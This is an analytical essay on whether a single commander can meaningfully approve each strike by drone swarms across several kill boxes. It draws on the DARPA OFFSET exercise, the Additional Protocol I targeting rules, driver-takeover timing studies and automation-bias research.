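A much larger number comes from a field exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last in OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

Two commanders took turns running a mixed swarm of small drones and ground robots in a mock town. They wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the town as a model on a table. On the main days of the exercise, the swarm had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. It classed the commander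 as overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3.1% (the paper's figure is 3.2%).

Some periods were worse than the average. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, one commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving, and 16.2% of the estimates from the first 35 minutes of that shift showed overload. The longest continuous overload of the exercise came the next day, when the communications network kept failing. It lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, long enough for several one-minute strike windows to open and close.

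The workload figures are fairly uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used a model to estimate visual workload, although watching the display was a large part of the job. The noise meter failed during every shift in which the team collected data, and they filled the gaps with random values around the average. The software had been trained on data from people who supervised a single simulated aircraft. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week, so an ordinary officer might have found the job harder. Still, they ran the swarm for shifts of up to three and a half hours, in bad weather and with unreliable equipment.

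Other studies found trouble when one person supervised five drones or 16 missiles. The OFFSET commander could run 100 robots mainly by giving orders to groups. An order, which the team called a tactic, might be to survey a building. The software could choose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle then planned its own route. The plan for 16 November began with eight tactics, which were supposed to send out all 91 physical vehicles. Eight groups is well within the range that operators handled in the older studies.

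Grouping drones increases the number one commander can supervise. If a group of ten can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out formula gives ten groups, or 100 drones. But if each drone also sent one strike request in those ten minutes, and each review took 20 seconds, the reviews alone would take 2,000 seconds, and the commander has only 600.

During the exercise, the commanders sometimes had to select vehicles individually instead of in groups. Once simulated vehicles had joined the swarm, the software could no longer determine which vehicles the commander meant to use, and a mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. One commander described feeling "red lined" at such times, and both said that selecting single vehicles added to their workload. Approving each strike separately requires that kind of individual attention every time.

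The OFFSET commanders also did not have to make most of the judgements that a strike requires. DARPA had placed printed, coded tags around the town that cameras could read easily, each representing something such as a hostile fighter, a non-combatant or a bomb. When a robot read a tag, the system looked up the code in a table to identify the object, so nobody had to decide from a blurred image whether a person was carrying a rifle or a shovel. A robot with the right equipment "neutralised" an enemy by exchanging a Bluetooth signal with the tag's device. Another team member told the commander which plans and tactics to start, and other people changed batteries and monitored safety.

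Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more mistakes and might increase the commander's workload. Live video had been of little use to them in earlier outdoor exercises because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. They expect even a few video feeds to add to the workload. A commander who approves strikes would depend on such video for each one.

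The results don't conflict, because OFFSET is good evidence that one commander can move a large swarm around four kill boxes but doesn't show how many strikes that commander could properly approve there.

### Recent work on swarms and weapon release

There appears to be no public study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how well one person approves weapon release for a swarm. The closest is *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025). Participants labelled 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile within a time limit. They had a rule to follow, so the judgement was simpler than in a real strike, but they still made errors under time pressure. The researchers then used the measured error rates to let software decide which objects to refer to the human and which to label itself.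 Participants did not release any weapons, and the study did not test the effect of having to keep several locations in mind.

An older experiment, reported in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012), did include weapon release. One operator supervised four simulated vehicles: two drones and a boat that searched for targets, and an armed aircraft. Only the operator could identify a target, and the aircraft needed the operator's approval to launch a missile. This is very close to per-strike approval, but the experiment compared ways to steer the planning software and did not vary the number of launches to approve. Operators who could combine several goals for the planner had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, but mission performance did not differ significantly.

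Most of the other recent studies measure how well people watch or recognise things. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 moving drones, one of which vanished, and asked for the colour of the missing drone. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it and removing eight or more raised it. If the same holds for kill boxes, opening two boxes at once could be worse than opening them one after the other. After a small decrease, people still felt some of the earlier load, so closing a box may not fully relieve the supervisor immediately. Watching coloured dots for seven seconds is very different from supervising armed drones, though, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of the monitoring.

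In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 participants observed and reported hazards among eight ground vehicles or 14 drones. The task in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) was closer to a strike decision because participants had to tell targets from non-targets with help from an AI cue, but they dealt with one view at a time.

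Armies and manufacturers have demonstrated larger and larger swarms, but these events show what the machines can do and give little evidence of how many one person can supervise. In a live test in Florida on 13 January 2026, one operator's three drones hit three targets at once, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). Auterion, whose software ran the drones, presented the test as a step towards "autonomous mass". In March, Chinese state television showed a system called Atlas, which lets one person control up to 96 drones. A person can easily "control" that many if the software chooses the targets, and in the broadcast, as described in SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, the software worked out which of three similar-looking targets was the command vehicle and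 sent drones to attack it.

The British Army compared human control of the swarm in its experiment this year to giving orders to a soldier. The Army's *Strength in swarms* explains that before the swarm acts, it needs clear rules about what it may do, and getting three countries to agree on those rules was a key part of the work. This is closer to authorising a kill box than to approving each strike.

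Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công* reported in April that Rostec, Russia's state arms company, had tested ten attack drones under one operator. One drone found a target and passed the coordinates to the rest. The operator confirmed the target once, and all ten attacked together. If the drones had found ten different targets, approving each strike separately would have required ten confirmations.

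## What an approval has to settle, and how long that takes

In the four-box example, the drone over the northern box is still turning to get a second view of the launcher under the trees. Before approving a strike, the commander has to know whether the box is still open, what the object is and who is near it. The commander also has to judge whether the strike would do too much harm to civilians, whether another method would do less, and whether anything has changed since the request came in.

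Most of these questions follow from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under its principle of distinction, forces may attack only military targets, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 51's rule of proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive incidental harm to civilians. Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take before and during an attack. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it generally accepts these rules as customary law, according to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019).

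### One request, question by question

The easiest check is whether the launcher is in an open box. Software can compare the launcher's position and the time with the box's outline and hours, and the northern box does not close until 10:00. But the headquarters may have closed it early, or added a no-fire area because a patrol has moved in. Staffs still track such changes by hand, so the display can be out of date.

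Identifying the object takes longer. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy rocket launcher normally meets both conditions, so the difficult part is confirming that the object is an enemy rocket launcher. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.

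The label on the commander's screen is only the closest match on the software's list, and it may come with a confidence score. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from a US policy group, describes a hypothetical naval officer who has time to read a score of 94% but not to ask what the other 6% contains, or whether the training data included this type of boat from this angle. A commander shown a launcher through branches has the same problem. A view from a second angle helps, and so would a radar track of a rocket fired from that spot, because radar doesn't depend on the camera.

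Several reports that agree can still be wrong, as Ramos found in Afghanistan. Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it make the decision. The enemy may also be trying to mislead the sensors. Yugoslav forces put out decoys during NATO's bombing campaign in 1999, and Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that this was generally a lawful ruse. Striking a decoy wastes a weapon, but mistaking a farm lorry loaded with pipes for a target may kill the driver.

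Checking who else is nearby is part of the same duty. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) at the time, argues that an attacker must gather information about the target's surroundings as well as the target. A map shows the farmhouse but not whether a family is inside. The operator can look for signs of people, such as smoke, washing or a parked car, but this means pointing the camera away from the launcher for a while. A report of no movement in the past minute doesn't prove that the house is empty.

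The commander then has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander can't finish this judgement until the earlier questions are answered. Four people in the house count heavily against the strike. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a friendly battalion offers a greater military advantage than destroying one that has run out of rockets, but a still image may not show which it is.

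Even if the harm would not be excessive, the attacker must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise it, as far as feasible. Quéguiner cites Allied aircraft in the Second World War, which bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. He also cites the 1991 Gulf War, when pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise so that bombs that missed would fall into the river. The commander with the launcher could send a drone with a smaller warhead, have it approach from the side away from the house, or wait until the launcher drives off the farm. Waiting spares the family, but the launcher may fire in the meantime.

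Lawyers disagree about how far this duty goes. Most hold that an attacker may choose freely among lawful weapons. Quéguiner thinks a state need not buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use the most precise ones it has when that is practically possible. Article 57 also requires an effective warning to civilians unless circumstances do not permit one. Warning the people in the farmhouse would probably also lead the enemy to move the launcher.

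By the time the commander has all this, the image in the request is a few minutes old. Article 57 requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999, after several attacks on a convoy in Yugoslavia, NATO planners began to doubt that the convoy was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to check. Its crew reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but notes that the doubts should have come before the first attacks.

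The duty can continue after launch. In the same campaign, a pilot noticed a church near the radar site under attack and steered the weapon into woods. In the kill box example, someone with a working abort button would have to keep watching the farmhouse until impact. An approver who has already turned to the request from the eastern box can't do that.

### What planners can prepare

A headquarters can work out parts of nearly every answer before the boxes open.

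| Question | Legal duty | Prepared beforehand | Known only at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target in an open box? | Mainly coordination and rules of engagement | Outline, hours, no-fire areas | Target's position, late changes |
| What is it? | Distinction and verification (Articles 48, 52 and 57) | Target list, known decoys, the software's error rates | What the sensors show and whether separate evidence agrees |
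| Who is near? | Verification and proportionality | Map of homes, schools and clinics, usual daily movements | Who is there now |
| Is the harm excessive? | Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Blast radius of each warhead, priority of each target type | The final weighing |
| Would waiting or another weapon help? | Choice of means and methods (Article 57) | Available warheads, preferred directions of approach | Which drones are close, what the target is about to do |
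| Has anything changed? | Duty to cancel or suspend (Article 57) | Who watches and who can abort | Almost everything |

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* likewise describes human judgement as spread over a weapon's whole life. Designers choose the training data and the screen layout. Commanders limit the area, target types and duration. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary, though in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. Still, the table's last column contains most of what could make this strike unlawful. Good preparation makes the remaining work quicker but does not eliminate it.

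An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes an imagined case in which a commander has 90 seconds to decide on an AI recommendation to strike. Most of the preparation is complete, because a partner country's intelligence staff have spent 16 hours studying movements around the target. The legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice, which is longer than the entire 20-second review assumed in the kill box example.

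If each of the six questions took only five seconds, a review would take 30 seconds. With four boxes, a request arrives every 30 seconds on average, so the approver would be busy all the time. A 20-second review allows just over three seconds per question, which is plausible only if the approver already has answers to most of them from the operator and the software.

### Whether a short strike window lowers the standard

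Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything "feasible" to verify the target and to take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. People often disagree about what is feasible in a particular case. An ICRC casebook lists factors that may influence this, such as the accuracy of the available weapons, how close civilians are, the safety of the attacker's own forces, and the importance and urgency of destroying the target.

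If urgency counts in deciding which checks the law requires, a short strike window reduces their number. Nobody can spend three minutes looking for signs of life in a farmhouse when the launcher will leave in fifty seconds. Quéguiner accepts that targets that appear suddenly call for a faster analysis using criteria set in advance, and that verification doesn't have to guarantee the right result.

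Schmitt and Schauss, both military law specialists, argue that attackers may sometimes strike despite some doubt, and that banning every such strike would contradict long-standing state practice. They cite the 2016 edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which the importance of winning often justifies acting on limited information in ways that would be unreasonable outside war. They reject a single threshold of certainty for all attacks. They use formulas to show how the factors in a targeting decision depend on each other, but warn against treating the decision as a calculation.

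There is also a strong case that doubt should stop the attack. Article 50 requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Schmitt and Schauss accept that doubt can rule out attacks on other objects too. Quéguiner takes this to mean that an attacker in doubt must get more information before attacking, and that bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. Even a rushed procedure must allow for practical precautions.

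During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces had a careful procedure for planned targets and a faster one for urgent targets. Quéguiner, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets. For targets that appeared suddenly, there was no time to make a precise enough estimate, so the bombing was often disproportionate.

The wording of Article 57 suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. The word "feasible" appears in the duties to verify and to choose careful methods, but not in the ban on attacks that would cause excessive harm or in the duty to cancel. On this reading, a short window can excuse a commander from making a check, but the commander still can't assume that the check would have found no problem.

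Suppose the request from the southern box, with its fifty seconds, shows a vehicle that has just fired a rocket from an empty field. The commander can approve the strike without a view from a second angle. If the image could equally show a lorry loaded with pipes, the commander has to refuse, even if fifty seconds is too short to find out more. Disagreement remains about moderate doubt, for instance when the vehicle is very probably a launcher and will soon fire on friendly troops. Schmitt and Schauss leave such cases to the judgement of a reasonable commander. That standard is little help to someone with fifty seconds, but no treaty sets a required percentage of certainty.

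The rules on attacks don't require a commander to attack, so letting a request expire without an answer doesn't break them, though soldiers may die as a result.

### Overload that the commander created

Some of the time pressure in the example comes from the battle and some from the way the commander has organised it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent from induced shortages of time. Leaders warned of nuclear missiles face an inherent shortage, because the missiles arrive in less than 30 minutes. A shortage is induced when superiors press people to keep up with a machine's output. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of Israeli forces' reported use of AI target lists in Gaza, which they consider a breach of the duty to take precautions.

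The southern target's fifty-second limit is inherent, because the vehicle will drive away whatever the headquarters does. The commander can't use all fifty seconds, and that part of the shortage is induced, because one person is covering four boxes and is still busy with the northern one.

A commander accused of approving a bad strike could argue that feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time, and that a shortage of trained people was one of them. The law doesn't require every force to have the best equipment. Quéguiner accepts that a party doesn't need sophisticated means of reconnaissance, and a similar argument could apply to a shortage of approvers. This argument is most convincing when the enemy caused the overload, for example with an attack across all four boxes that nobody could have expected.

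It is much weaker when the headquarters could have predicted the overload. A staff officer could do the calculations in the queue example the day before. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, and Quéguiner argues that this is a separate duty which covers movements and deployments before any attack. Applying that duty to the decision about how many boxes one person should cover would be a small step. Quéguiner also holds planners and decision-makers responsible when they have reliable intelligence but make the wrong decision through incompetence or negligence.

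No international court appears to have ruled on whether self-created overload is a defence. It would probably be a better defence for a junior approver who made an honest mistake than for the commander who assigned that person four boxes. Even the approver's defence is weakened because an approver who has no time to examine a strike does not have to approve it. The commander can also close a box once requests start to pile up.

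### Situation awareness in three levels

The law sets no minimum time for an approval. Psychological research can at least show how long people take to understand a scene. The usual starting point is human factors researcher Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, whose three levels are perception, comprehension and projection.

In the launcher case, perception means noticing the vehicle, the trees, the farmhouse and the countdown. Comprehension means understanding how they fit together, for example that the house is within range of the blast and that the raised tubes mean the launcher is ready to fire. Projection means predicting that the launcher will fire and leave, or that people who have just come out of the house will be beside it when the weapon arrives.

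Each level builds on the one before. An approver who hasn't noticed the house can't consider it when judging civilian harm, and one who misreads the tubes will wrongly predict what the launcher does next. Identifying the object and the people near it is largely perception, weighing the harm requires comprehension, and deciding whether to wait requires projection. An approver who has just switched from another box first has to rebuild their picture of the area.

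### Drivers who take back control

There is far more research on car drivers than on people who approve strikes. ARI's article uses the driver research to argue that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. It proposes a five-second minimum for many lethal decisions.

These figures most closely match an experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. Afterwards, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or as fast as their own.

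Participants' errors in the number of cars levelled off at about 7 seconds, and their errors in the cars' positions levelled off by 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. So 7 seconds was roughly enough to count the cars, but too short to work out how they were moving, which a person needs to know to predict what will happen. There is less evidence for the lower figure of 3 seconds. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. They generally found 12 seconds sufficient, and the minimum was 3.

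Other experiments measured what drivers did. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested BMW employees in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while they worked on a distracting visual task. Then an accident appeared ahead, and they had either five or seven seconds to take over. Drivers who braked did so after 2.1 seconds on average in the five-second group and 3.1 in the seven-second group.

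The drivers with less time decided faster but generally made worse decisions. Three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder for a car in the blind spot. This had no consequences in the simulator because no car was there. An approver would make a similar mistake by identifying the launcher correctly without ever looking at the farmhouse.

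Drivers needed longer when the danger was hard to see. In *Timing of Unstructured Transitions of Control in Automated Driving*, Mok, Johns and colleagues handed control to drivers 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a road hazard. Few drivers with two seconds got past it safely, and those with five or eight did considerably better. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) tested a hidden danger: a place where a pedestrian might step out. Drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect it as reliably as people who had been driving all along.

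Averages across many studies look shorter because the timing ends when the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button, which can happen well before the driver understands the traffic. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), but the averages reported in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

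The longest times don't show how long people need either, because the average of nearly 20 seconds came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and no reason to rush. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed amount of time suits everyone, because some people take much longer than the average. They also found that too much time can make drivers less alert and takeovers worse.

A correct decision is also poor evidence that someone understood the scene. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) asked 32 people to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking and doing nothing after watching short driving clips. With 3 to 9 seconds to look, they chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75–80% of the time when a stopped car blocked the lane. But in 31% of the cases where they correctly chose to swerve right, they left out the car in the left lane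 when they rebuilt the scene, although that car was the reason to go right. An approver could similarly make correct decisions without noticing what was next to the target, and a log of approvals might not show this.

### Why judging a strike is harder

The motorway tests mostly measured perception, and the scenes were simple. A driver can see at once that a stopped car is an obstacle, and it doesn't matter who owns it. An approver has to decide what the object is, whose it is and what it is for, often from a poor image, and the enemy may be trying to disguise it.

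Braking also gives drivers a reasonable fallback. In the 2020 experiment, when the right answer was to swerve left, participants gave 26 wrong answers, and 23 of these were to brake, which would at least have softened the collision. A driver who starts to turn the wrong way can often correct it within a second. But if an approver refuses a strike on a launcher, it may fire on friendly troops, and if they approve the strike, there may be no way to call the weapon back. An approver may also have to weigh the military gain against the lives of people in a house, which drivers don't normally have to do.

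An approver has some advantages over the drivers in these studies. Many of the drivers were looking at another task when the warning came, whereas an approver is already watching a screen and doesn't have to steer. Experts can also recognise some things quickly. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second found 70% of the obvious cancers, compared with 98% when they had unlimited time. For subtle cancers, the figures were 30% and 74%. A trained approver might recognise a tank on an open road at a glance but need much longer to recognise a vehicle under trees.

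The driver studies therefore don't give a safe minimum time for approving a strike, and three to seven seconds is probably too short for most requests. With 12 kill boxes, an approver would have at most 10 seconds per request. Participants in the motorway experiment needed about 10 seconds to place up to six cars on a plan of the road, without having to decide whether any of them was a lawful target.

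## How time pressure changes the decision

An approver with ten seconds per request has to answer on less evidence than one with a minute. People who answer faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A common explanation is that people collect evidence until they have enough for one answer or the other. When time is short, they can search faster, settle for less evidence, or accept someone else's answer. Every request arrives with the software's label, so an approver always has an answer to accept.

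### Stopping the search early

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports an experiment on how time pressure shortens a search. Forty-five people with no screening experience looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other had 10. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then went grey. Participants uncovered small parts of it with the mouse, so the researchers could see how much of each bag people had searched.

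Participants who had 10 seconds answered correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those who had 5 seconds. Most of the difference came from missed weapons. Hurried participants moved the mouse faster but still uncovered less of the bags that had no weapon before answering. A short limit therefore mainly shortens searches that end in an answer of "no weapon", since people can stop once they find a weapon but should otherwise search the whole bag.

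An approver who has time to check only a launcher and half the farmyard around it will probably see no one, and may approve the strike on the grounds that nobody is near the launcher. As more kill boxes open, the command post's records would show fewer requests for a second angle and fewer questions to the operators, and more approvals would rest on the first still image.

### Which answer becomes easier

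Rieger and colleagues analysed the luggage experiment using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two cases apart from which way they lean when unsure. Participants with 5 seconds were worse at telling bags with weapons from bags without (1.96 on the theory's scale, against 2.81). They were also less inclined to answer "threat" when unsure, though one might expect haste to make people say yes more readily. The rules may have contributed, since failing to answer in time counted as "no threat".

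Haste could therefore make one commander approve too many strikes and another too few, depending on what each looks for. A commander who looks for a reason to refuse, such as a person in the farmyard, approves the strike if none turns up, while one who looks for proof that the object is a launcher refuses without it. When a label is already on the screen and a countdown is running, commanders probably look more often for a reason to refuse. A lower threshold would then lead them to approve blurred or half-hidden targets that they would have queried with only one kill box open.

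### Narrowed attention

In the luggage experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 10 seconds found weapons equally well anywhere in the image, but those with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was in one of the other three quarters. Looking first where a weapon is most likely to be is a sensible shortcut, and it helped hurried participants miss fewer weapons.

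An approver reviewing a strike in a kill box is most likely to look at the centre of the image, where the software has marked a vehicle. A hurried approver would recognise the vehicle fairly well but be worse at noticing a person at the edge. Similarly, an approver dealing with a rush of requests in the northern box may not notice if headquarters adds a no-fire area in the quiet southern one.

People may not realise that their attention has narrowed. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) discusses submarine crews who have to review a stream of alerts about cyber attacks. It notes that an overloaded operator never perceives the alerts outside a narrowed field of attention, and that the failure has no outward sign. The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiment of its own. If it is right, though, asking approvers whether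 they feel in control of all four boxes would be a poor way to find out whether they are.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a commander might approve a strike on a farm lorry that the software has labelled a launcher, or overlook a real launcher in plain view because the software sent no request.

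One likely cause is anchoring. People start from the first answer they see and adjust it as they think, and under time pressure they stop adjusting sooner. Blame may also play a part. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrules the software can expect personal blame if that turns out badly, while one who follows it can blame the AI. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, already treated automation and accountability together as ethical pitfalls of decision support systems, especially military ones.

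*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of time pressure directly. For 20 minutes, 316 online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through rules on the screen. Some had no timer, while others saw timers, including one that recommended a maximum of 60 seconds per patient. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants got full marks for the best medicine and half marks for the second-best.

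| Help from the AI | Score without timers | Score with timers | Followed wrong or second-best advice, without timers | Followed wrong or second-best advice, with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The AI greatly helped the average score of people in a hurry. The timers lowered it by 15 points without the AI and by only three with it. But people who saw the advice first also followed poor advice much more often when they were hurried. This hardly affected the average, because most of the advice was good. An approver's main purpose is to stop wrong requests, so the last column matters more for strikes than the scores do. Approval requests also resemble the arrangement with the highest figure in that column, because the approver sees the label before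 forming an opinion.

People may defer to a machine even without a deadline if they have seen too little to be sure. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked as enemy or civilian by a symbol. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

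When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their first answers had been right in 72% and 65% of trials, but after the robot disagreed, only 54% and 41% were right. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and they could take as long as they liked to make the final decision. Those who changed their answer had been less confident of it than those who kept theirs. An approver who has only glanced at an image is in a similar position. However, Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was nothing like real military targeting, and a force is unlikely to field software that gives random advice.

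Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on automation. Rieger and colleagues gave participants an aid that was right 85% of the time, and the hurried group relied on it no more than the other group. Participants did slightly better without the aid (88.3% correct) than with it (86.3%), so they had little reason to rely on it. In Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues' *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, participants matched missiles to missions, with tighter timing towards the end. They used the automation significantly more often under pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

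Automation bias would lead an approver with several boxes to accept the label even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the approver might accept the launcher under the trees even though a radar track shows that the rocket came from a different field.

### The machine's confidence score

Confidence scores seem like a way to save time, because the approver can quickly approve requests with high scores and study the rest. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested something similar. In the study, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%.

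When the software gave a high confidence score, the students decided faster and accepted more of its advice, both correct and wrong. When the score was only moderate, they rejected more of both. The gains and losses cancelled out, so students who saw the scores were no more accurate overall than students who didn't.

Explaining the advice was more useful but did not fully compensate for having less time. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject similar advice. They were less accurate with 12 seconds. Showing them more of the software's reasoning improved their accuracy but didn't eliminate the effect of the shorter time limit, possibly because they also needed time to read the explanation.

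An approver with several boxes would probably start to rely on the confidence scores, giving requests marked 95% a second or two each, whatever the image showed. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate in that place and on that day. But a good decoy can get a high score because it looks so much like a launcher, and a score for the vehicle's identity contains no information about a nearby farmhouse.

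### Habit and fatigue

More accurate software can make an approver worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If 2% of requests are wrong, an approver sees about 49 good ones for every bad one, and after a few hours checking starts to feel like a waste of time. The approver would then review requests faster as the shift went on, and would spend no longer on difficult requests than on easy ones.

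Commanders may also keep rushing after the time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Once they had worked with timers, they stayed fast without them. A burst of requests at 07:30 could therefore shorten reviews at 08:30, after the queue has cleared. The researchers also found that people who relied too much on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. A force might be able to identify such people in training.

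People start to ignore software that is often wrong. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. Staff learn which types of alert are usually false and stop looking at them. If the drones have reported tractors as air defence vehicles all morning, the approver may dismiss a report of a real air defence vehicle at noon.

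*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a four-month study of working screeners at an international airport, provides some evidence on fatigue. In the study, 22 screeners inspected cabin baggage for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others stopped after 20 minutes, when European rules require a break or a change of task. The share of prohibited items that screeners found stayed stable when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, they sped up and missed more.

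The number of requests may therefore matter more than the time on shift, at least in the first hour. The four boxes in the example stay open for four hours, which is far longer than any of the screeners worked without a break. A tired approver might handle an occasional request well at 09:45 but do badly if an attack produces 12 at once.

### Experiments with soldiers

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. Trained soldiers might do better, and there is some evidence that they do.

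In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could then change their answer after receiving advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but these rounds differed in how much of the aircraft was visible as well as in the time limit, so haste may explain only part of the increase. After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most.

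Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, but this made little difference to the civilians. The researchers conclude that cadets trust such systems more appropriately and suggest that military education may be the reason.

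The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, against 52% for the civilians, who could have got 50% by guessing. People who know the answer have less reason to change it, so skill at the task could account for much of the difference. The study also didn't compare hurried cadets with unhurried ones. Its results are encouraging about training, but they don't show that a trained officer can review a strike properly in seven seconds.

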